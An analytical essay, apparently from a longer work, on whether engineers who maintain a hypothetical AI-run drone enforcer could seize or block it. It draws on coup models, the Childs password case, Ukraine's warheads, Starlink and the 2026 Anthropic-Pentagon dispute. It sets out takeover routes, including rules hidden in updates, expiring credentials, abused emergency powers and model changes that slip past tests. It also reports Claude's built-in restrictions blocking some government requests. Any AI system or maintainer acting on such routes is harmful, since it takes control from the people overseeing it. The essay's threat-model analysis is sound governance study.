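A guardsman who wanted a new emperor also had to persuade other guardsmen, or at least be sure that they would stand aside. Two hundred men were a small part of the guard in 193, and Dio thought that Pertinax could probably have had them killed, because the night guard and the cavalry were there to protect him. Chaerea failed in 41 because he couldn't persuade soldiers who had been on his side the day before. No one has to persuade a drone that accepts M's key, or worry that it will switch sides the next day. A plot that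 once needed hundreds of willing or indifferent soldiers might need only the few engineers who can approve an update.

These engineers would still have to deal with everyone outside the enforcer's reach. Julianus had the palace, the guard and the Senate's vote, and lost them all to Severus, a governor with three legions. If A's officers keep an army of their own, one of them could move against M's candidate as Severus did against Julianus. He could also move against R, which is the danger the parties hoped to avoid when they gave the enforcer its drones.

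## When those who could seize power stay loyal

If A's officers kept an army, they could move against R in any year of the pact, but most armies leave their governments alone most of the time. The online study *coups and regimes* counts 491 coup attempts worldwide since 1950. Over more than 12,000 country-years, that is about one attempt per country every 25 years. Anyone who accepts premise 4, that maintainers can act together and gain by it, has to explain why so many soldiers with similar opportunities don't act on them.

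### What the coup statistics count

About half of those attempts succeeded, 245 out of 491. An ordinary army wouldn't necessarily have even odds, because officers who expect to fail mostly don't try. Some plots also never become attempts. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, of which 281 were conspiracies that went no further, and it can't include plots that nobody discovered. Attempts also cluster in a few places, so the average of one attempt in 25 years is a poor guide to any particular country. Eleven countries account for 31% of the attempts in *coups and regimes*. Bolivia had 23, and Venezuela had 13, all of which failed.

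Such lists also omit some disloyalty that should worry the parties. Powell and Thyne, who maintain another worldwide list, count only illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the head of government. This definition excludes an engineer who hides a rule in an update, because the act isn't open, and a guard who stays in his barracks while a crowd storms the palace, because he isn't attempting anything.

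### Why a dangerous enemy can keep an army loyal

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. This is called the *guardianship dilemma*. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue that a dangerous enemy does not necessarily make a coup more likely, even though the ruler has to arm his soldiers more heavily, because a usurper would have to fight the same enemy.

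Their model has two players, a ruler and a general. The ruler chooses how competent a general to hire, which social group to hire him from, and how many troops and weapons to give him. The general decides whether to attempt a coup, and then the enemy attacks. The general fights the enemy if he stayed loyal or his coup succeeded, and the ruler fights if the coup failed.

Personal rule is worth 1 to the general, and defeat by anyone leaves him with 0. If he stays loyal and beats the enemy, he keeps *b*, the value of his place under the existing order, which is higher for generals from privileged groups. A coup costs him *c* whether it succeeds or not. His strength *s* is his competence multiplied by his resources, and he beats an opponent of strength *x* with probability *s*/(*s* + *x*). The ruler's own defences have a strength of 1 and the enemy's strength is *T*, so the general compares these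 two amounts:

- loyalty: *b* × *s*/(*s* + *T*)
- a coup: *s*/(*s* + 1) × *s*/(*s* + *T*) − *c*

McMahon and Slantchev draw their graphs with *b* at 0.25 and *c* at 0.30. Suppose the general is also four times as strong as the ruler's own defences.

| Enemy's strength | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The general rebels when the enemy is absent or weak and stays loyal once the enemy's strength reaches about 3.3. A stronger enemy makes both rebellion and loyalty less attractive, because a general who loses the war loses everything either way. But a coup reduces the general's payoff by 0.30 however strong the enemy is, and this reduction matters more as the general becomes less likely to keep the prize.

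If both players know how strong the enemy is, coups never happen in the model. The ruler can work out the largest army the general would not use against him, and gives him no more than that, even if it leaves the country poorly defended. Coups can happen when only the general knows the enemy's strength. If the ruler thinks the enemy is probably strong, he pays for a larger army, which the general uses against him if the enemy turns out to be weak. If he thinks the enemy is probably weak, he keeps the army small, which protects him from a coup but not from an enemy who turns out to be strong.

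### Coups in the middle of wars

The statistical evidence fits this account, but other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. Piplani and Talmadge found that coups are less likely during wars, but they think this is because soldiers at the front have fewer opportunities and are less sure who would join them. Arbatli and Arbatli found fewer coups during international crises. They think a crisis makes a ruler's promises to the army more believable and rallies the public around him.

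Recent events in the Sahel are harder to reconcile with the model. Vanguard's *Coup D'etat* (2025) reports that soldiers in Burkina Faso carried out two coups in 2022 after claiming that their leaders had failed to contain jihadist violence. In Niger, which faced a similar insurgency, members of the presidential guard overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023. According to Modern Ghana's *Africa coups*, the guard's commander replaced him. Powell and Thyne provisionally list another attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

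McMahon and Slantchev could reply that the officers and the presidents disagreed about how serious the insurgency was. That may be right, but it is hard to test because, as they admit, such disagreement is hard to measure. Their claim that a usurper must then face the same enemy is better supported. Mali's officers took power in 2020 and again in 2021, and in September 2025 jihadists began a fuel blockade that weakened their government.

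The Sahel coups may instead reveal a limit of the model, which gives the general the same chance against the enemy whether or not he removes the ruler. Officers who blame the president for losing the war think they would have a better chance without him. Suppose the enemy is as strong as the army in the table. Loyalty is then worth 0.125 and a coup 0.10, so the general stays loyal. But if he believes the ruler's interference halves the army's chance of winning, he values loyalty at only about 0.06 and rebels.

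M's engineers could reason the same way. If the parties take a week to approve each security update while foreign hackers look for a way into the drones, the engineers may conclude that only a takeover can save the enforcer. Even if they believe this sincerely, they could still end up in control of the palace.

### Guards who stand aside

Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that soldiers can betray a ruler either by staging a coup or by declining to defend the ruler against an uprising or rebellion. Competent forces often survive a change of regime intact, because the new rulers need soldiers too. So a capable army may give a ruler little protection even if it has no wish to take power. Paine makes an exception for radical movements that threaten the regime's entire elite. Officers would then have no place under the new rulers, so even a competent army would fight.

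Evidence on how dictatorships end gives Paine's argument some support. In *Why Dictatorships Fall*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) find that military juntas usually negotiate a peaceful transition to democracy, whereas personal dictators often fight to the end. One possible reason is that officers, unlike personal dictators, expect to keep their careers under the next government.

A ruler still can't ignore the danger of a coup. McMahon and Slantchev report that coups caused more than two-thirds of unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. That figure leaves out leaders who left lawfully, and it may be a poor guide to the present. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, point out that the share of autocrats who lost power in coups fell after the Cold War. Military regimes made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990,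 but less than 10% when the two were writing.

Paine disagrees with McMahon and Slantchev about whether rulers want capable officers. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler always does best to hire the most competent general available and control him by limiting his resources. They followed the careers of the 27 men who served with Saddam Hussein in Iraq's high command at the end of its war with Iran. By 1990 or 1991, 11 still held the same posts and 8 had been promoted, although the war that had made their skills necessary was over. McMahon and Slantchev couldn't trace four of the others. In Paine's view, rulers put competence first only in narrow circumstances, because a capable army that can expect to survive the ruler's fall has little reason to save him. Evidence from one country can't settle the question, especially since Saddam drew many of his generals from groups that depended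 on him.

M fits Paine's description of a competent force better than most armies do. Suppose A's officers march on the palace and secretly promise M's engineers that they will keep their jobs whoever wins. Severus made a similar promise to the Praetorians and broke it, but A would have good reason to keep its promise, because it would need somebody to maintain the drones. M could let the drones' credentials expire that night and blame a fault, without having to redirect anything.

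R could make A's promise less believable by making sure A could hire another team after winning. He could also try to convince the engineers that A would imprison them, as in Paine's exception. But they would probably know how hard they were to replace.

### What it costs to keep maintainers loyal

The parties could pay M to stay loyal. Suppose M's engineers could seize the enforcer with probability *p*, that control would be worth *V* to them in every later period, and that they would get nothing if they failed. An attempt would then be worth *pV* per period on average, so they would do at least as well by staying loyal only if their total wage per period were at least *pV*. If *V* is 100, engineers with a 30% chance of success need a wage of 30, and those with a 90% chance need 90.

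If the pact yields 100 in total, R, A and B have only 10 left to share in the second case. M takes most of the gains without being a party to the pact or disobeying an order. The parties might then prefer the distrust they started with.

The illustration leaves out punishment. If a failed attempt led to prison, the engineers might lose as much as they would gain from control, 100 a period. With a nine-in-ten chance of success, they would still need 80 a period to stay loyal, but with a three-in-ten chance they would need nothing. The threat of prosecution therefore strongly deters maintainers who would probably fail but barely deters those who would probably succeed.

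A high wage keeps M loyal only if M expects it to continue, which brings back the commitment problem. McMahon and Slantchev discuss a 2010 model by Besley and Robinson in which, when conflict over public spending is serious, a ruler can't credibly promise soldiers enough to keep a full-sized army loyal, so he keeps the army small. In response to a related theory, McMahon and Slantchev reasonably point out that a government can't disband its army overnight, so the continuing danger of a coup gives it a reason to go on paying. Similarly, the parties would be foolish to cut M's wage as long as M could seize the enforcer.

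But the parties also want to make M weaker, and M can foresee this. Suppose they are training a second team that will reduce M's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.3 after one year. After that, they will need to pay M only 30 a year. Over ten years, seizing control now is worth 0.9 × 100 × 10, or 900, to M. Staying loyal is worth 370, even if the parties pay the full 100 in the first year. A promise to keep paying 90 would solve the problem if M believed it, but the parties will have no reason to keep that promise once the second team is ready. Training a substitute is therefore safest before M becomes strong, because starting late may provoke the takeover the parties wanted to prevent.

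### How an enforcer changes the maintainers' choice

The enforcer would weaken several of the restraints in McMahon and Slantchev's model. To make the pact secure, R, A and B hand over their own weapons, which is like reducing the ruler's defences. If those defences fall from 1 to 0.25 in the earlier example, the enemy's strength must exceed about 5.2, rather than 3.3, to keep the general loyal. An effective enforcer also defeats rebels and deters invaders, so there may be no enemy that strong left. McMahon and Slantchev's game ends when the enemy attacks, but they warn that in practice the sudden end of a threat could be very dangerous for a ruler who has armed his soldiers to meet it.

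The cost of a takeover could fall even further. A general has to move troops through the capital to attempt a coup, whereas an engineer may only have to approve an update. With *c* at 0.10 instead of 0.30, and the ruler's defences back at 1, the enemy's strength has to reach 18 before the general stays loyal. If the cost were zero, the enemy's strength would make no difference, because it would reduce the value of loyalty and of a coup in the same proportion. The general would only compare *b* with his chance of beating the ruler. Even real foreign threats may therefore restrain M much less than they restrain an army.

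M would also know more than the parties about attacks on the enforcer, and McMahon and Slantchev expect trouble in that situation. Suppose M reports that foreign hackers are close to taking control of the drones, and the parties respond by letting M install updates without their approval. M needs those powers if the danger is real, but if it was wrong or lying, it has them with no hackers to fight. The parties could reduce the risk by hiring their own analysts to read the same attack records and by making emergency powers expire after a few days.

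The parties have an advantage over a ruler with an army because they can give engineers broad access for maintenance while restricting the keys that make the drones accept an update. McMahon and Slantchev assume that whatever makes soldiers better at fighting the enemy makes them equally good at overthrowing the ruler. They acknowledge exceptions, such as submarines, which aren't much use in a coup, but think these matter little to the dilemma. Such exceptions could matter a lot for an enforcer, because engineers can look for flaws, run tests and write repairs without holding the update keys.

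They could also copy rulers who choose generals from privileged groups. When Syria received advanced tanks, the regime gave them first to units under officers from the Assad family's Alawite minority. An engineer who benefits from the pact similarly has less to gain by seizing the enforcer. But R, A and B don't belong to the same group. An engineer from A's camp might not want to rule but still be willing to redirect the enforcer in A's favour.

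### A team of engineers and an engineer alone

McMahon and Slantchev treat the general as one person who decides for the whole army, and they acknowledge that this leaves out how people organise a coup. Real plotters must prepare in secret, rely on accomplices who may back out, and win over or neutralise units that know nothing of the plan. McMahon and Slantchev suggest that these problems could explain why the very large armies of the Soviet Union, China and North Korea stayed out of politics, although they think such cases are exceptional.

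If a takeover of the enforcer needs many engineers, M has the same problems. Suppose each person the ringleader approaches has a one-in-ten chance of reporting him. A plot of five then stays secret with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and a plot of twenty with probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. The parties can lower these odds by rewarding and protecting informers.

The plotters would also need to trust one another after they had won. Whoever held the keys could cheat the rest, much as R was tempted to cheat the factions that put him in power. An engineer who expects this may prefer to keep a safe salary, or may report the plot before somebody else does.

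Professional norms would probably also help, though it is hard to know how much. Many scholars of civil-military relations think a professional culture that keeps officers out of politics protects governments. Engineers routinely review one another's work and report faults, but few have ever had the chance to take over a state, so their usual honesty may be poor evidence of what they would do given that chance. An engineer who dislikes what M is becoming can also resign. The plotters then lose her skills and have to worry about what she will say. But if everyone with scruples leaves quietly, the parties will have to rely on less scrupulous engineers.

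Most of these safeguards fail if one engineer can approve an update alone, because he has no accomplices who might betray him or cheat him afterwards. The norms then have to hold for every member of the team. If M has fifty engineers and each independently has a 1% chance of being willing to seize power, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is. If a takeover needs five willing engineers, the chance that M has at least five is about one in seven thousand.

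Wages also fail to keep a team loyal if each engineer could seize power alone. In the earlier illustration, a team with a three-in-ten chance of success needed 30 in total. If a takeover requires all ten members, that is 3 each. But if any member could act alone with the same chance of success and keep the whole prize, the parties would have to pay each of them 30. The total would be 300, three times what the pact yields, so the parties couldn't afford it. To pay the whole team enough to stay loyal and still have something left, they would first have to lower each engineer's chance of success to below one in ten.

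Prosecution can still deter an engineer acting alone if the police and courts don't depend on the enforcer and he thinks he might fail. If he did take over, he would immediately need colleagues to keep the drones flying by replacing rotors and renewing credentials, and any of them who could install an update alone could remove him as he removed R. He would have to pay them to stay loyal, so the takeover would be worth less to him than the 100 he had hoped for.

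## Technicians and suppliers who controlled systems they did not own

The main threat to an engineer who takes over a system alone is police and courts that don't depend on that system. In 2008 San Francisco used both against an engineer who withheld the passwords to the city's computer network. Ukraine had no comparable authority to turn to in the early 1990s, when Russia held the launch codes for nuclear warheads on Ukrainian soil, or after 2022, when an American company decided where Ukrainian troops could use its satellites. In 2026 the US military had a dispute with Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, partly because officials feared that the company could interfere with a system they relied on.

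### The San Francisco passwords

Terry Childs was the principal network engineer in San Francisco's technology department. He had built much of FiberWAN, the network that connected the city's offices and carried their email, payroll files, police documents and jail bookings. By 2008 he was the only person who had the passwords to its main machines.

On 9 July Childs's managers told him they were moving him to other work and asked for the passwords. He gave some that didn't work and then refused to give any more. Within days the police arrested him, and a judge set bail at $5 million. City technicians tried to break back into the machines with help from Cisco, the manufacturer. On 21 July, after locking the city out for twelve days, Childs gave the passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, who visited him in jail.

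The network ran normally the whole time, and city staff could still send email, but nobody except Childs could change a setting or repair a fault. Prosecutors said the network would eventually break down. Childs had kept the settings of some machines in memory that a power cut would wipe, and had disabled the usual way of recovering a lost password. He said this protected the network from anyone who stole a machine. That may be true, but the same measures can also lock out an employer.

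Childs probably had redirecting power as well. Someone with sole control of a network's routers can usually copy its traffic or redirect it, and Childs's managers had little chance of noticing. Prosecutors also accused him of attaching unauthorised modems, but a judge dismissed those charges before trial, and nobody showed that he had used the network for his own ends. In April 2010 a jury convicted him of denying computer services to an authorised user. He got four years in prison, and a judge later ordered him to pay the city about $1.5 million.

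Childs argued that he was protecting the network from people who weren't competent to run it. His managers had asked for the passwords in front of others, with more people listening by telephone, and he thought reading them out would break the city's security rules. Jason Chilton, a juror and network engineer, voted to convict but told reporters afterwards that the managers had also handled the matter badly.

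M's engineers could use the same defence, and might believe it. If R demands the update keys at midnight, an honest engineer may refuse because she thinks R means to cheat B. The parties could avoid some of these disputes by writing down in advance who may ask for the keys and how. San Francisco had left this so unclear that a jury had to decide who counted as an authorised user.

The city won because Childs was one man whom the police could arrest, and because the deputies could keep him locked up without the network whose passwords he held, even though it carried the jail's booking records.

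### The warheads left in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads and more than 2,500 shorter-range ones remained in Ukraine. The strategic warheads were intended mainly for use against the United States. On paper, Ukraine had the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. It sent the shorter-range weapons to Russia by May 1992 but kept the strategic ones, on 176 missiles and a few dozen bombers, while it bargained over them.

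Ukraine held the missile silos and bases. In 1992 its government took over the administration of the units there, and many of their officers swore loyalty to Ukraine. But the general staff in Moscow kept the codes that unlocked the missiles, so Ukraine could not launch them itself. Under an agreement of December 1991, the Russian president would decide on any launch with the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, but Ukraine had to rely on Russia to seek that consent.

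Russia could block a Ukrainian launch by withholding the codes, and Ukraine could probably have blocked a Russian launch from its territory by occupying the silos or cutting their links with Moscow. Neither could quickly redirect the missiles against the other's wishes. Ukraine would have had to replace or bypass the locks and then reprogram the targets. It had some of the necessary skills, because a factory in Dnipropetrovsk had built many of the Soviet Union's largest missiles and a firm in Kharkiv had designed guidance systems. Some analysts thought Ukrainian engineers could have done this in a year or so, though others were more doubtful. Even if they had succeeded, intercontinental missiles are poorly suited to striking a neighbouring country.

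Ukraine also depended on Russia to maintain the warheads, though this problem was slower to develop. Many warheads contain tritium, a form of hydrogen that strengthens the explosion. Tritium decays by half about every twelve years, so a warhead loses roughly a quarter of it in five years without a refill. Other parts also need inspection and replacement, and the plants and specialists for this were in Russia. Ukraine had no factory for warheads or for the material inside them. In 1993 Russian officials warned that the warheads in Ukraine were becoming unsafe, but Ukrainians suspected that the warnings were partly meant to pressure them. That September the two countries' presidents signed agreements at Massandra in Crimea, including one on servicing the weapons, but the deal soon collapsed in a dispute over which warheads Ukraine had agreed to give up.

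Russia also depended on Ukrainian maintainers. Its heaviest missile, the SS-18, came from Dnipropetrovsk, and Ukrainian engineers helped service it for about two decades after Ukraine's independence. This gave Ukraine no obvious leverage over Russian policy. When military cooperation ended after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Russia gave the work to one of its own design bureaus. An owner who can go several years without a supplier before any harm results has plenty of time to find another.

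The United States and Russia both wanted the nuclear warheads out of Ukraine. They settled the dispute with pressure and payment, since no police force could settle one between two states over nuclear weapons. In January 1994 the three countries' presidents agreed that Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel, American aid and security assurances. That December, the Budapest Memorandum set out the assurances, and the last warheads left in June 1996.

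People still disagree about what Ukraine gave up. Some think it surrendered a nuclear deterrent it could have made usable, a view that won supporters after 2014. Others think it had expensive weapons it couldn't fire or maintain, and that keeping them would have left it isolated. On either view, possessing the weapons was worth something because Ukraine could trade them. But Ukraine had to deliver first and rely on promises afterwards, much like a faction that backs a ruler before he wins. Once the warheads were gone, it had much less leverage to enforce those promises. Russia broke its assurances in 2014, and no court could make it withdraw.

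R, A and B could own every drone and server and still be in Ukraine's position if M alone held the keys. They could keep M from using the machines on their premises, unless the drones stopped them. To use the machines, they would need engineers who could replace the locks, and enough time to do it.

### Starlink in the war in Ukraine

Unlike Childs, SpaceX owns the system it controls, the satellites that provide Starlink's internet service. The company switched on service in Ukraine within days of Russia's full invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian troops, who came to depend on the service, soon used it to pass orders, direct artillery and fly drones.

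The best-known story about Starlink's limits concerns coverage near Crimea in 2022. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said he had refused an urgent request to extend coverage there because he did not want SpaceX to take part in a major escalation of the war. He was responding to an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of him, printed in the *Washington Post* in September 2023. It said that Musk had secretly told engineers to switch off coverage in the area, and that Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack the Russian fleet had lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on. Isaacson accepted that he had misunderstood, and the newspaper corrected the extract.

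The drones washed ashore in both accounts, but the supplier's responsibility differs. A supplier who cuts off service during an attack takes away something the user already relies on, while one who declines to extend it leaves the user no worse off, provided the user knows where coverage ends. According to Isaacson's correction, the Ukrainians had thought coverage reached Crimea.

SpaceX did restrict Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to limit this use, which she said it had never intended. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, a more serious claim that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage over areas including parts of the Kherson region in late September 2022, while Ukrainian forces were advancing there. At least a hundred terminals reportedly lost service, and an attempt to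 surround Russian troops stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, Musk did in Kherson roughly what Isaacson had wrongly said he did near Crimea.

SpaceX can choose whom to block as well as where. In February 2026, after Russian troops had used smuggled terminals, the company and Ukraine's defence ministry restricted service in Ukraine to terminals on an approved list. Ukraine welcomed the change because it hurt Russian forces, but SpaceX could use the same control to disconnect Ukraine's terminals. SpaceX had no redirecting power over Ukrainian drones, since it couldn't order them to attack targets of its choosing. In a close battle, though, choosing who stays connected could matter almost as much. M could do something similar by renewing the credentials of some drones and not others.

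In September 2022 SpaceX wrote to the Pentagon that it could not go on paying for the service in Ukraine, which it said would cost nearly $400 million over the next twelve months. After the letter became public, Musk said the company would carry on anyway. The letter could have been the start of a hold-up or a fair request from a firm that was giving away an expensive service.

Ukraine could not overrule SpaceX. It couldn't arrest Musk, and the nearest alternative, the European company Eutelsat, could offer only a small fraction of the terminals. Ukraine relied instead on governments with more influence. The Pentagon took on a contract for Starlink in Ukraine in 2023, and Poland paid for many of the terminals. Musk said he would have extended coverage to Crimea if the American president had told him to. The president could therefore probably have overruled the company, but he had interests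 of his own.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the American government had its own dispute with a supplier. The Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, had been using Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department demanded in autumn 2025 that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that existing law had not anticipated AI's surveillance capabilities and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

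Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that his department had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

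In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The department had mainly warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found that this warning rested on "a core misunderstanding" of the technology. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, or see what users ask it. The company also had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions, which existed only in the contract. It would have to train a new model to change Claude's behaviour, and the department and its cloud providers would test that model before the department decided whether to deploy it.

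The government then argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a new version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could try this, and that the government had no evidence that its tests would miss it. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, without first giving the company a chance to respond. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

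Lin's finding about the tests is limited. The government did not contest Anthropic's evidence, so nobody had to prove that the tests would catch a well-hidden change. The auditing experiments with planted loyalties suggest that the tests might miss such a change.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (case No. 26-1049). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national-security work, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account critical of the ruling, reports that the government had already dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment.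 The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, writes that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Anthropic later resolved those problems.

The two courts disagreed less about the technology than their results suggest. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" and requires no bad motive. Katsas did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but reasoned that a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating how it works. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and PJ Media's *Claude's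 Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that she thought the majority had read "manipulate" more broadly than Congress intended.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that the company argued the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to deny the request, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

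Both sides had reasonable concerns. A commander has to know before an operation whether the software will do a lawful task, and voters can remove a president but not a company's executives. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vital supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly and had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. A firm that knows where its product fails also has good reason to say so before anyone uses it in a weapon.

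Anthropic could not stop the copies of Claude already in service, but it could decide what to train into the next version and whether to supply one. This gave it blocking power over new versions, and perhaps redirecting power if a hidden change could get past the department's tests. M would have more power than this if it could also update an enforcer in service. The parties would therefore do well to copy the department's arrangement, in which the customer holds the working copy and chooses when to replace it.

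### What the owners could fall back on

| System | Who could block | Who could redirect | What overruled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's network | Childs, over changes and repairs | Probably Childs, though nobody showed that he did | Police and courts, in 12 days |
| Warheads in Ukraine | Russia and Ukraine | Neither at first; Ukraine perhaps after a year or more | Pressure and payment from larger states, over more than four years |
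| Starlink in Ukraine | SpaceX, by area or terminal | SpaceX could not direct Ukraine's drones | Nothing that Ukraine controlled |
| Claude in the US military | Anthropic, over new versions | Anthropic, if a hidden change passed the tests | The department's power to buy elsewhere, with 180 days for removal |

San Francisco and the Department of War could do without the people they had fallen out with. The city could jail its engineer, Childs, and rebuild his settings at some cost. The department could use other AI companies. Ukraine could not arrest Russia's general staff or get the codes elsewhere, and it had no full replacement for Starlink. Technical skill seems to have mattered less than whether the owner had an alternative. Childs went to prison even though he probably had more complete control over FiberWAN than SpaceX had over Ukraine's drones.

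The owners who won also had time. FiberWAN kept carrying traffic while Childs was in jail, and the deployed copies of Claude kept working while the lawyers argued. The sea drones, by contrast, needed a connection that night. Suppose an enforcer needs an urgent repair twice a year on average, at random times. The chance that it needs at least one during a dispute is about 6% if the dispute lasts 12 days and about 63% if it lasts 180 days. M could make that overlap much more likely by starting the dispute in a week when A's officers are restless.

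Selection bias probably makes owners look more successful here than they usually are, because court records don't include the supplier who quietly gets a higher price or the engineer whom managers have learned not to contradict. Childs had run FiberWAN largely on his own terms for years before he was known outside the department. If he had never refused to hand over the passwords, he might have continued to do so until he retired.

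The winning owners did not get everything they wanted either. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the two restrictions, but he removed Claude instead. Courts and rival suppliers can free an owner from a supplier more easily than they can make that supplier do good work. A jailed engineer may hand over his passwords but can still withhold what he knows about the system's faults.

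### When the enforcer commands the police

R, A and B would have given the enforcer much of the power San Francisco used against Childs. Suppose M's chief engineer refuses to hand over the update keys, and a judge orders his arrest. In San Francisco, officers arrested Childs and deputies kept him in jail. Under the pact, the drones would do both jobs, and a system the engineer maintains would control them. If he has installed the rule that makes the drones ignore any order to detain a member of M, the judge's order has no effect.

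The parties could keep a small human police force independent of the enforcer, with its own weapons, pay and radios. Two hundred officers could easily arrest a team of fifty engineers but would be too few to threaten A's regiments. They would also make the engineer's hidden rule much less useful, because they could arrest him even if the drones did nothing. If M had done no more than stop the drones, the police would be enough, since a grounded drone can't protect anyone.

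The police would not be enough if M had redirected the drones to defend itself. A force that could beat the drones would bring back the guardianship dilemma, because its commander could also overthrow R or rob B. A modest outside force therefore works well against a maintainer with blocking power, but poorly against one who can turn the enforcer's weapons on the police. It is most useful early, while M is still preparing the update and has nothing to defend itself with.

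Courts depend less directly on force. Judge Lin had no troops, and she ruled against the government that commands them. Yet Mondaq reports that after her preliminary order of 26 March, the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, announced on 3 April that it was restoring Anthropic's products. Officials obeyed because they expected other officials to obey, and because ignoring a judge could have ended their careers. A ruling against M could influence people in a similar way. Banks might refuse M's transfers, and junior engineers might resign or hand over what they knew. But the ruling would have no such effect on a drone that checks only whether an order carries the right key.

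Other suppliers would be harder to use as well. A standby team could replace M only if it could reach the machines. Cisco's engineers could work on FiberWAN because the city still controlled the rooms where the routers stood. The enforcer's drones guard the ministries, and perhaps the data centre too, so M could keep the new team out. The parties could put the servers in buildings that the drones don't guard, but A's officers could then seize them more easily. The parties could also keep a switch that cuts the power to every drone, but using it would end both M's control and the enforcement of the pact. R, A and B would then be in the same position as before the pact, except that each would have given up weapons.

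If M controls the drones and the parties can't switch them off, the parties can only look abroad for help. Ukraine had to rely on Washington to influence SpaceX, and it got a settlement over its warheads only after the United States and Russia had agreed on what they wanted. A neighbouring state with a large army could probably remove M for R, A and B, but it might then insist on choosing the next maintainers.

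## Whether the chain of guardians can end

If R, A and B ask a neighbouring state to remove M, they need somebody to restrain that state, and somebody else to restrain that guardian. This is the *regress of guardians*, in which every guardian needs another. Premise 5 of the objection is that the maintainers have no guardian above them who is independent of the enforcer and needs no guarding. If the regress never ends, premise 5 is true of every enforcer. But courts, banks and armies also lack a guardian who needs no guarding, and many of them work tolerably well.

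### Juvenal, Plato and the true game

In a satire about husbands who put their wives under guard, the Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards. He thought a husband could trust the guards no more than his wife. The economist Leonid Hurwicz borrowed the question for his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), which contrasts it with an older and more hopeful passage in Plato's *Republic*. In that passage, Socrates says that a city's guardians must not get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

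Hurwicz thinks newspaper reports disprove Glaucon's view, because they show that present-day officials need oversight and get a lot of it. He asks whether that oversight can work. Some economists say that an arrangement enforces itself if no player can gain by changing only his own strategy. Hurwicz disagrees, because this test covers only the moves that the rules allow. He adds the illegal moves and calls the result the "true game". Enforcement succeeds when the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones.

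In the pact's legal game, R hands over offices and revenue, A and B support him, and M installs the updates that the parties have approved. In the true game, R can also bribe M, A's officers can march on the palace, and M can hide a rule in an update. The parties built the enforcer to make their own illegal moves unattractive, but it restrains M only while M does not change the relevant rules.

### Where Hurwicz thinks the regress can stop

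Some penalties need no human guard. Hurwicz mentions devices in car parks that slash the tyres of drivers who use the wrong exit, and tribes that left culprits on an island too far from shore to swim. He calls such devices "perhaps least important". An AI enforcer resembles a very capable version of them in that R cannot bribe it, but it differs when it needs repair. Spikes also wear out, but anybody can see when they are blunt, and a mechanic who files them down gains only free parking. M's repairs to the enforcer are hard to inspect, and a dishonest repair could put M in power.

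Hurwicz gives more weight to people he calls *intervenors*, who want the rules kept and have enough power, money or standing to make lower guardians keep them. He thinks such people exist, though they may be rare, and that some judges are among them. An honest engineer inside M could refuse to sign a bad update or warn the parties about it. A respected judge could order M to stop, though the drones would not respond to his orders. The parties would also have to keep finding such judges. If each new judge has a 90% chance of being an intervenor, the chance of getting five in a row is about 59%.

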